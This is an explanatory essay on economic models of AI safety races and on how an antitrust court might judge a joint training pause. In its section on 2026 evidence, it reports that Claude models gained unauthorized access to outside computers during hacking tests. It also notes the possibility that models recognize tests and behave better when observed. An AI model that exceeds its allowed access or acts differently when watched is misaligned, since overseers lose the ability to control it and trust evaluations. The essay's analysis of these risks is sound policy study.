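In a race to the bottom, each company cuts safety to keep pace with its rivals, and all of them end up worse off than if none had. Economists use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, to work out when this happens. In most of their models of the AI race, rivalry can make companies careless, but the models differ on whether more rivals make the problem worse.

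### The first model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more, so a team gains less by cutting safety.

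Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. This may be realistic, because AI researchers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous, which matters only if the team wins. With *n* equally placed teams, each wins with probability 1/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

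*s* × *e* ÷ μ = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams choose full safety, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. Halving their enmity would cut that chance to 20 percent. Teams take less care when there are more of them because each expects that another team will probably be the one to build the AI.

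Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams usually take more risks when they know more about one another. Their formulas give these results for μ = 2 and *e* = 1:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's skill | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. Adding teams can occasionally reduce the risk. If teams know only their own skill and μ is 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team rarely beats four others.

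*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) traces the danger of shared information to an extreme assumption in an earlier model, that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. If luck also plays a part, telling rivals where they stand can make the race safer, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. This matters for proposals such as Amodei's to give outside evaluators more access, since tests of how dangerous a model is may also reveal how capable it is.

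Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could merge, build trust, or agree to be safer than they would be under competition. The model has no customers, so it cannot show what such an agreement would cost buyers.

### Launching now or testing first

A more recent model, from *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), does include customers. In it, two companies can either launch an AI system immediately or test it for one period and launch it in the next. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe in the period when it launches, and the company then withdraws it. The paper compares what the companies do separately with what would maximize their combined profit.

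In the simplest version, tests detect every unsafe system. Waiting then removes the danger and costs only one period of sales. The companies may still rush because of a first-mover advantage, the lasting gain in market share from releasing a product before rivals. In AI, this advantage could come from user data, which helps a company improve its model, or from customers' switching costs. A company with a better model can also use it to build the next one faster.

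The model uses five quantities:

- λ (lambda) is the chance that a company's system is unsafe.
- *L* is the company's liability for a catastrophe if it serves the whole market. The unit is the profit it would make in one period by selling a safe system to the whole market.
- δ (delta) is the importance of the second period relative to the first.
- ρ (rho) measures how closely the two systems' dangers are linked. At 0 they are independent, and at 1 the systems are either both safe or both unsafe.
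- *k* is the market share that a company keeps in the second period if it launched first and its rival launches later. It is more than half.

The expected payoff in the first period for a company that launches alone is

*Es* = (1 − λ) − λ*L*

The gain from launching before the rival is

*Ep* = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(*k* − ½)

In this second formula, (1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ) is the chance that both systems are safe. The companies compete in the second period only if both systems are safe, and the one that launched first then gets an extra share of *k* − ½.

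If *Es* is negative, the companies maximize their combined profit by waiting. But if *Ep* is larger than the first-period loss, each company launches immediately whatever the other does. If *Ep* is less than half the loss, both wait. Between those two cutoffs, each company wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. The lower cutoff is half the loss because companies that launch together split the market, so each bears only half the loss.

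Suppose λ = 0.55 and *L* = δ = 1. Then *Es* is 0.45 − 0.55, or −0.10. The table shows one company's expected profit over both periods.

| *k* | ρ | *Ep* | Both wait | It launches, rival waits | Both launch | It waits, rival launches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.225 | 0.260 | 0.175 | 0.090 | Both launch |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.061 | 0.349 | 0.310 | 0.299 | 0.288 | Both launch or both wait |
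| 0.6 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.175 | 0.180 | Both wait |

When *k* is 0.8 and ρ is 1, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival waits, a company earns 0.260 by launching and 0.225 by waiting. If its rival launches, the company earns 0.175 by launching and 0.090 by waiting. Both therefore launch and earn 0.175 each, although they would have earned 0.225 if both had waited. Their launches also create a 55 percent chance of a catastrophe that testing would have prevented.

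If the dangers are independent (ρ = 0), a company prefers to wait if it is confident that its rival will wait too. Rushing is less tempting because a company with a safe system may get the whole market without launching first, if its rival's system turns out to be unsafe. AI companies use similar methods, so their risks are probably linked, which makes a rush more likely.

When companies only need reassurance, public statements like the ones the executives made in September 2026 might be enough, even without any promises. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would gain by breaking its word, so the companies would need monitoring and penalties, which, as Felstead pointed out, make an agreement easy to prove in court. The companies would therefore face the greatest antitrust risk when they most needed an agreement.

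### Who gains when both companies wait

Suppose the companies in the prisoner's dilemma agree to wait. To see how a court might judge the agreement, also assume that a safe system gives buyers a consumer surplus of 3 in each period, and that a catastrophe does 10 of harm to bystanders, who recover 1 in damages from the companies.

| | Both launch | Both wait | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus | 2.70 | 1.35 | −1.35 |
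| Combined profit | 0.35 | 0.45 | +0.10 |
| Bystanders' uncompensated harm | −4.95 | 0 | +4.95 |
| Net social welfare | −1.90 | 1.80 | +3.70 |

Buyers lose and the companies profit, as in an ordinary cartel. A court that followed the consumer welfare standard would condemn the agreement. So would a court that counted profits as well as buyers' losses but ignored bystanders, because the combined welfare of buyers and companies falls by 1.25. Only a court that also counted the harm to bystanders would find the agreement beneficial.

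The agreement works in this example because the companies' combined interest happens to favor waiting. Choi and colleagues show that joint profit and social welfare favor the same decisions only if

*L* = *D* ÷ (1 + *C*)

Here *D* is the total harm from a catastrophe and *C* is the consumer surplus from a safe system, both in the same units as *L*. A company that gets a quarter of a product's benefits should bear a quarter of its harm. If it bore all the harm, it would be too cautious. In the example, the right liability is 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5. At that level *Es* would be −0.925, and both companies would wait without an agreement.

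No company could pay its share of the harm from the worst catastrophes. Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create, which implies that a company should bear about 2 percent of the harm. If a disaster killed 8 billion people and each life is valued at $10 million, the company's share would be $1.6 quadrillion, more than ten times the world's annual output.

This limits what a slowdown agreement can achieve. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could earn $10 billion in one period from a safe launch. Its liability cannot exceed 100 times that profit, so *Es* is negative only if the chance of a catastrophe is above about 1 percent. Two such companies facing a 0.5 percent chance of killing everyone would maximize their combined profit by launching immediately. If they cared only about profit, they would not agree to slow down even if antitrust law let them.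 The case for letting companies coordinate therefore depends partly on executives caring about things other than profit, such as their own survival.

### When companies wait too long

Competition can also make companies too slow. If tests sometimes miss an unsafe system and two rivals' systems share the same flaws, each company can learn about its own system by watching what happens when the other launches, so each would prefer the other to go first.

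For example, suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the systems are unsafe, tests catch 70 percent of unsafe systems, and *k* is 0.6, with *L* and δ still at 1. A company that launches alone earns 0.04, while its rival waits, learns from the launch and earns 0.16. If both wait, each earns about 0.047, which is more than it would earn by launching alone. So both wait and earn about 0.09 in total, although they would have earned 0.20 if either or both had launched.

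When Choi and colleagues raise the risk in their general model, companies stop rushing and free ride in this way instead. Once the risk passes about 73 percent (with *L* = δ = 1), companies hold back whether or not they compete. Competition therefore leads to reckless launches mainly when the risk is high enough to make waiting worthwhile but too low to deter companies from launching.

A court should be wary of treating the free riding as a harm. Choi and colleagues find that if a catastrophe would be bad enough, society is better off when nobody launches early, unless the second period matters much more than the first. Their model also assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and that people survive to use what they learned, which would not be true if a disaster killed everyone.

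### Does it matter how many companies race?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to cause an existential catastrophe but slows its development.

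When the same total resources are split among more companies, the companies spend a larger share on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Once the number of companies passes a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would also hurt companies that stayed out of the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

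Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it. Building it safely is worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every company 300. Winning the race then has an expected value of 70 − 90, or −20, so each company would prefer that nobody built AGI. But losing has an expected value of −90, so if somebody is going to build it, each company would rather be the winner.

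Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches a similar conclusion about a race between countries. If a disaster would harm a player equally whether it races or waits, that harm does not affect its choice. Tan calls the conditions under which players race despite an expected loss the "suicide region". He also argues that smaller disasters will not stop the race, because the prize for winning will be just as large afterwards. Leading companies publicly endorsed a slower pace soon after the OpenAI agents' attacks in 2026, which is some evidence against this, although a company gives up much less by endorsing a slowdown than by delaying a product.

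The cost cancels out only if a company's decision to race doesn't affect the risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), co-written by Leonard Dung, argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that people overestimate the benefits of winning. In the example, suppose that if one of two companies dropped out, the other would slow down and the risk would fall from 30 to 5 percent. A company would then expect to lose 15 by dropping out and 55 by staying in with an even chance of winning. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a company can benefit from credibly committing to go slower, because its rivals then slow down too.

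In their model, consolidation among AI companies can improve welfare "in some environments", but this does not imply that regulators should always welcome mergers. The effect of restricting resources also depends on the number of companies. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. When there are few companies, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because the companies devote some of them to safety. Above the critical number of companies, extra resources make it more dangerous. Limiting access to computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry.

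A year earlier, one of the three had reached a very different conclusion about how the number of developers affects safety. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each choose how tightly to restrict their own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more useful in competition, but also more likely to cause a catastrophe that hits everyone. A single developer would choose complete safety. Safety is lowest with two rivals, at least if each fears a catastrophe more than it wants to win, and adding more rivals makes everyone more careful.

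In Polborn's numerical example, the chance of a catastrophe is

1 ÷ [1 + *N*² ÷ (*N* − 1) × (1 + π/*N*) ÷ (απ)]

*N* is the number of players, and π is the value of winning as a fraction of the loss from a catastrophe. The letter α measures how strongly the competition favors the player with the loosest restrictions. The formula gives these results for π = 0.1, so that each player fears a catastrophe ten times as much as it wants to win:

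| Number of players | Chance of catastrophe if α = 3 | Chance of catastrophe if α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

If a small advantage is decisive, players who badly want to avoid a catastrophe may still run a 42 percent risk of one.

Polborn's model and *Racing to the Precipice* disagree about the effect of adding competitors mainly because they make different assumptions about whose carelessness causes the disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's does. A team in a crowded race will probably lose, so it has little to fear from its own carelessness. In Polborn's model, the least careful player determines the risk, even if it loses. A player that becomes the least careful is therefore exposed to all the risk it adds, however many rivals it has. It also gains less from carelessness as the number of rivals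 grows, because a small advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. The 2026 model adds another reason why more competitors could raise the risk, since it spreads the same resources over more companies.

Polborn's assumption seems more realistic for a world where several companies release powerful models and any of them could cause a catastrophe. But his players share a single danger threshold, so ten equally careful players are no more dangerous than one. If each company's model had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 10 percent with two companies and about 40 percent with ten. That increase could easily outweigh the extra care Polborn predicts.

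The models therefore provide no general safety argument for or against a merger. In Polborn's model, a merger that reduced three companies to two would make the race more dangerous, while one that left a single company would end it. The implications for slowdown agreements are clearer. In the model, the keenest competitor determines how reckless every company is, so if that company stays out of an agreement, the others gain no safety by holding back.

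### Agreeing on timing without agreeing on prices

Companies that coordinate on safety don't need to discuss prices, and a price agreement could make the race worse. In an extension of their model, Choi and colleagues assume that price competition lowers profits and benefits buyers whenever both companies are selling. Each company then has less reason to launch early, because leading the market is worth less.

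In the prisoner's dilemma in the table, if price competition cut the companies' profits by 30 percent whenever both were selling, *Ep* would fall from 0.135 to 0.0945, and both companies would wait. If they then fixed prices and recovered the lost profit, both would go back to launching immediately. Someone concerned only with catastrophic risk would therefore have reason to support the per se rule against price fixing. But price competition does not always make companies cautious enough. Choi and colleagues find that it sometimes increases the companies' joint interest in waiting by more than it reduces each one's temptation to rush.

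The models give more support to agreements on testing and release dates. If both companies promise to test for one period, they remove the advantage of going first and can still compete on price and quality afterwards. Such agreements are harder to defend under antitrust law, because an agreement on release dates can look like a restriction of output. CNAS, a national security think tank in Washington, has asked policymakers to clarify when AI companies may coordinate and share information about safety (CNAS, 2026).

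An agreement on timing could also hold for years and then fail as AGI gets close, when it matters most. In the revised version of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Tan finds that checks on AGI research slow the race during development but make it less stable near the end, when one side might break away and win. Tan argues that well-designed liability could still deter an unsafe launch. The flaws that might cause human extinction could also cause smaller disasters, which a company would survive and have to pay for. A company that cannot tell in advance which kind of disaster it risks would have reason to avoid both.

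The companies would have less need for an agreement if being first mattered less. In the table, they rush when the first to launch keeps 80 percent of the market but wait when it keeps 60 percent. Antitrust agencies could reduce the advantage of launching first by making it easier for customers to switch, which would also fit the consumer welfare standard. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. That would give customers cheaper alternatives to the leading companies' products, but nobody could withdraw such a model if it turned out to be unsafe. Choi and colleagues also recommend giving academic researchers more access to data and computing power, so that AI systems don't all share the same flaws.

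### Does rivalry make real companies less careful?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In the models, a company that pauses alone may lose customers without making the world much safer, which could explain the decision. But the decision counts against the more hopeful prediction that rivals will slow down in response to a credible commitment. Either rivals did not find Anthropic's commitments credible, or the commitments did not change their plans. Competition may not have been the cause, because a company might also drop a pledge if it became less worried about the risk or wanted more freedom.

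Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic the same month. In a letter that Choi and colleagues quote, he wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He didn't say in the quoted passage where the pressures came from, and he added that he had seen the same thing in himself and in society at large.

Tan cites OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband the safety team that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever had led until they resigned. Leike complained that OpenAI put products first, which supports Tan's reading. But even a monopolist could put products first to earn revenue, so the complaint alone does not show that competition was the cause.

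Better evidence would compare the same company under more and less competition. The history of the atomic bomb offers a rough comparison. Some leaders of the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the ocean. One of them, Arthur Compton, wrote that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. According to an account that Polborn quotes, Compton decided to proceed after calculations put the risk slightly below three in a million, though Polborn thinks such precision was a fantasy. Fear of a German bomb helps explain why the physicists continued. But dangerous work that starts in a race can continue without a rival. Emery and colleagues report Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose.

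Tan notes that Amodei, Altman and Musk have each justified their companies' efforts partly by saying that their rivals would be less safe. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, these companies have high enmity because each sees another's victory as close to a disaster, so sincere concern about safety could make the race more dangerous.

Companies sometimes follow one another toward more caution, as when Altman promised to match Anthropic on access for outside evaluators. That fits the prediction that one company's commitment can make its rivals more careful. But a company can let in evaluators without giving up any sales, so Altman's promise is little evidence of whether OpenAI would match a delay that reduced its sales.

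## A hypothetical six-month pause: proving catastrophic risk to a court

Suppose three frontier developers agree to a six-month pause on training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold for a frontier model under California law. Outside inspectors check how the companies use their chips. The companies keep selling their existing models, compete on price as before, and promise to spend the pause on safety research. A subscriber sues them under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

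After the engineers' case, a US court would probably refuse to hear the argument that the pause makes anyone safer. Even if a judge heard it, counted the safety of bystanders, and applied the rule of reason, the companies would still have to prove that their pause reduces the risk of something that has never happened.

### Who must prove what

The subscriber must first show that the pause probably harms buyers. The companies' written terms help, because they state what the companies will not do and for how long. But the subscriber also needs evidence that the companies would have trained better models in those six months, and that other developers could not have supplied such models instead. The companies could argue that other developers will supply them, so buyers lose nothing, but this would damage their own defense because a pause doesn't make anyone safer if it only moves the most advanced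 training to another company.

The companies then have to justify the pause. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, the Supreme Court wrote that limits on price and output leave the defendant with "a heavy burden of establishing an affirmative defense". The companies would have to show both that AI is dangerous and how this pause would address the danger. They would do better with a specific claim, for example that researchers need about six months to finish a method for detecting hidden abilities in a model, and that all three companies will use it before they release anything new. A judge can ask who is doing that work, how far along they are, and how anyone will know whether they have succeeded.

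In a civil case, a party normally has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. The companies therefore have to prove only that the pause probably makes a catastrophe less likely, not that one will probably happen without it. A judge who is 60 percent sure that the pause cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent can find that it has a benefit, although a catastrophe is unlikely even without the pause.

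Some courts already reason this way about medical negligence. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), the Washington Supreme Court let a case go ahead over a late cancer diagnosis that had allegedly cut a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39 to 25 percent, even though the patient would probably have died either way. But AI companies have no equivalent of the patient records that doctors use to estimate those percentages.

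### Doubts about competition and doubts about benefits

In 2001, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided two antitrust cases about two months apart and treated uncertainty very differently in them.

In *FTC v. Heinz*, the second and third largest makers of jarred baby food in the United States, Heinz and Beech-Nut, wanted to merge to compete with Gerber, which had 65 percent of the market. Heinz had the more efficient factory and Beech-Nut had the better recipes. The companies said that making Beech-Nut's food in Heinz's factory would cut its processing cost by 43 percent. The judges wanted more than "mere speculation and promises about post-merger behavior". They noted that processing was only part of the cost of making baby food, and that nobody had explained why Heinz could not develop better recipes for less than the price of buying Beech-Nut. They blocked the merger while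 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursued its case, although at that stage the FTC only had to raise serious questions about the merger.

In *United States v. Microsoft*, the government accused Microsoft of protecting its Windows monopoly by suppressing the Netscape browser and the programming technology Java. Neither could replace Windows, but they might eventually have weakened its monopoly if enough programmers had written software for them instead. The trial judge had not found enough evidence that they would already have given Windows real competition without Microsoft's interference, but the appeals court still held Microsoft liable. It asked only whether they "reasonably constituted nascent threats" when Microsoft acted. The judges reasoned that nobody can reliably reconstruct how a suppressed product would have developed, and that the company that suppressed it should bear the consequences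 of that uncertainty. However, they wanted clearer proof before breaking up Microsoft.

Merger law also demands firmer evidence of benefits than of harms. In *Brown Shoe* (1962), the Supreme Court said that Congress had been concerned "with probabilities, not certainties" when it restricted mergers. Lianos, in *Synthetic futures and competition law*, cites economists who find that a merger can be anticompetitive even if a rival's unfinished product has only a low chance of reaching the market. But the enforcement agencies wrote in their 2023 merger guidelines that they would credit a claimed benefit only if the evidence for it did not depend on "the subjective predictions of the merging parties".

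A slowdown agreement would face both attitudes. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that one of the three companies would have made a breakthrough during the pause worth $5 billion to buyers, and a 20 percent chance that the extra research would prevent $5 billion of damage. Each has an expected value of $1 billion, and each depends on models that do not exist yet. A judge who followed *Microsoft* on the breakthrough and *Heinz* on the damage might count only the lost breakthrough.

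Courts have good reasons to be harder on defendants, who know more about their own plans than anyone else and have a motive to exaggerate. Companies that choose to restrict competition can also fairly bear the risk of failing to justify it. But this reasoning is weaker when the benefit goes to bystanders. If the companies fail to prove that the pause works, bystanders lose the protection, even though they are not responsible for the agreement or the gaps in the evidence.

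### What the companies could show in 2026

The companies could start with the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. This definition helps the companies because a billion-dollar cyberattack is much easier to prove plausible than human extinction, but it includes no estimate of how likely such an incident is. The subscriber could add that California's legislators responded to the risk by requiring safety plans and incident reports, not a halt to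 training.

Expert estimates of extinction risk differ too widely to prove much to a court. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, was 0.38 percent. A federal judge may admit expert testimony only if it rests on reliable methods, and nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against past cases. The estimates also do not measure how much a six-month pause would change the risk.

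The executives' own statements could be used against them. So8res (2026), a critic of Anthropic, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that the heads of AI companies often admit that AI far more capable than people could well wipe out humanity. But when an interviewer asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill everyone, he said the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high". If Anthropic were one of the three companies, the subscriber would certainly quote Amodei's answer.

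Incidents are better evidence because they happened. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during tests of hacking ability. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the cases. A later search of about 481 million found no others as serious.

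These incidents support the claim that developers can lose track of what their models are doing, but they are weaker support for a pause. The harm was far below SB 53's threshold, better-isolated tests might have prevented it, and a ban on new training would not have changed the models involved, which already existed. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company also wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", though it later walked the letter back.

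Tests of what models can do have a different weakness. In June, METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the results to be informative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes, in which case they might behave better in tests than elsewhere. These problems suggest that the danger could be greater than anyone has measured, but showing that the measurements are poor only partly helps a defendant who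 has to prove the danger.

Outside reviews of that August report are probably the best evidence available, and both sides could use them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed for METR Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, which would help the subscriber's case. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

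The companies could build a respectable argument on this. If limited ability keeps the risk low, the next big training run could remove the main protection, so a pause in training would address the source of the danger. The subscriber's lawyers would reply that the review was, in the reviewers' words, "relatively lightweight" and used no evidence beyond Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

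METR had deeper access for its next review, which concerned the risk that AI will automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. For the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. A judge can order a company to hand over secret documents under seal, but that would not settle what they show, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

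The companies' past reassurances could also weaken their case. They have told regulators and customers that their models are safe enough to sell, and would now be telling a judge that the next ones may be too dangerous to train. The two statements are consistent if current models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, but a jury might not accept that. Evidence about Anthropic also proves little about the other two companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, begins to fill that gap.

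### Would something milder work as well?

If the companies show a benefit, the subscriber can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would achieve it. In *Alston*, the Supreme Court said companies do not have to use "anything like the least restrictive means". The Ninth Circuit asks whether the alternative would be "virtually as effective" without costing significantly more.

The subscriber could suggest that each company pause alone, which antitrust law allows. When Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause alone, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. The companies would have a stronger argument if they cited the economic models of the AI race, in which pausing alone may achieve little.

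Another candidate is the accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as the signatories and describe the commitments as voluntary. The commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues more generally that AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Measures like these might work as well as a pause if the danger is a carelessly run test, but they would do much less if the danger lies in training a more capable model at all.

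The subscriber's best suggestion may be a pause that applies only to models that fail a safety test. It would restrict far less training than a blanket pause and focus on the models most likely to be dangerous. But METR could not find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities, so a conditional pause might let a dangerous model through. Poor tests therefore help the companies defend a blanket pause against this alternative, even though they also make the danger harder to prove.

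A judge would also look for signs that safety is a pretext. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. "Moat-digging" implies that they wanted to keep competitors out. That accusation does not fit the hypothetical pause well, because the pause binds only the three companies and gives everyone else six months to catch up. It would fit much better if the three also persuaded chip suppliers to stop serving newcomers.

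In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts almost this question. One answer it offered was that existing law can already recognize "genuine, narrowly tailored" cooperation. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. A fixed six-month halt for every large model, whatever its test results, would be hard to call narrowly tailored.

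### Which mistakes correct themselves?

With evidence this uncertain, the judge may well make a mistake, so it matters which mistake would be worse. Antitrust law's usual answer comes from "The Limits of Antitrust" (1984), by the law professor Frank Easterbrook. If a court wrongly acquits a company that overcharges its customers, the high profits attract competitors and prices eventually fall. If it wrongly condemns a useful practice, other companies have to give it up too, and competition can't correct the mistake. "A practice once condemned is likely to stay condemned, no matter its benefits," he wrote. On this view, judges should acquit when in doubt.

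The argument can be put as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the conduct is harmful, *A* the cost of a wrongful acquittal and *C* the cost of a wrongful conviction. The court should condemn the conduct only if

*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*A* + *C*)

Suppose either mistake costs $1 billion a year, but competitors correct a wrongful acquittal in 3 years and a wrongful conviction lasts 20. Then *A* is $3 billion, *C* is $20 billion, and the judge should be at least 87 percent sure before condemning.

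The premise that the market will repair a wrongful acquittal fails when the harm is irreversible, because new competitors can bring down a price but cannot undo a catastrophe. It also matters whether the pause might prevent a disaster or might make one more likely by letting a less careful developer take the lead. The table shows how the formula's result changes if one of the mistakes costs $3 trillion on average.

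| Which mistake risks a catastrophe | Wrongful acquittal | Wrongful conviction | Condemn if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $3 billion | $20 billion | 87% |
| Acquitting a pause that raises the risk | $3 trillion | $20 billion | 0.7% |
| Condemning a pause that lowers the risk | $3 billion | $3 trillion | 99.9% |

Easterbrook's framework still works as a calculation, but it no longer supports a general rule of acquitting when in doubt. The argument for acquittal is even stronger if the pause lowers the risk, but if the pause raises it, the framework favors condemning when in doubt. Easterbrook also accepted that courts should condemn plain cartels, so he might not have given the three companies the benefit of the doubt anyway.

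People who still favor the framework would have another objection to the defense. In *California's Ill-Advised Turn Toward Europeanized Theories of Harm For Single-Firm Conduct*, Manne, Auer and Albrecht complain that reformers want to expand antitrust liability based on "possibility theorems", which show that a practice could do harm but not that it often does. They worry that generalist judges would have to choose among competing theories with no realistic way to do so. The same objection applies to game-theoretic models of AI races. Anyone who rejects such models when a plaintiff uses them against a dominant company should be equally skeptical when three dominant companies use them to defend a pause.

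### Tiny chances of enormous losses

A court that decided cases by multiplying probabilities by losses could approve almost any cartel. Suppose cement makers fix prices and overcharge their customers by $1 billion. They argue that expensive cement slows the construction of data centers and so reduces the chance that AI kills everyone. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, lowering that chance by 1 in 80 million would offset the overcharge, and nobody could prove that the cartel doesn't lower it by that much.

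Nobody could prove that the cement cartel lowers the risk, either. Builders could reply that expensive cement slows the construction of secure laboratories and shelters, and so raises the risk by 1 in 80 million. When neither side has evidence, multiplying by an enormous number makes the dispute look more important without making either claim more likely. The cement makers should lose because they have not shown that their cartel lowers the risk.

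One response is to ignore very small risks. In the *Benzene* case (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a strict limit on workers' exposure to benzene, which can cause leukemia, because the safety agency had not first shown that the existing risk was significant. Justice Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a glass of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, while a one in a thousand chance of dying from gasoline vapors might be. Ignoring small risks makes sense for risks to one person at a time, but it works badly for catastrophes. A one in a million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 deaths on average. A minimum standard for the quality of evidence would exclude the cement makers without excluding small risks of catastrophe.

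### Precaution with a threshold

Supporters of the precautionary principle have long thought about a minimum threshold of evidence. Lianos distinguishes a weak version of the principle, under which uncertainty does not normally justify ignoring a serious risk, from a strong version, under which regulators *must* act once the evidence passes that threshold. He wants competition authorities to rely more on precaution with AI, but he writes about threats to competition and expressly excludes existential ones.

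Precaution has some precedent in competition law. Lianos describes one set of experiments in which pricing algorithms in a simulated market learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating with one another. Another researcher noted that many such results were fragile, and studies of real markets were rare. Members of the US Congress still introduced bills in 2024 to restrict pricing algorithms. The evidence that AI models might escape human control also comes largely from artificial tests, so it would be odd to dismiss it for that reason alone.

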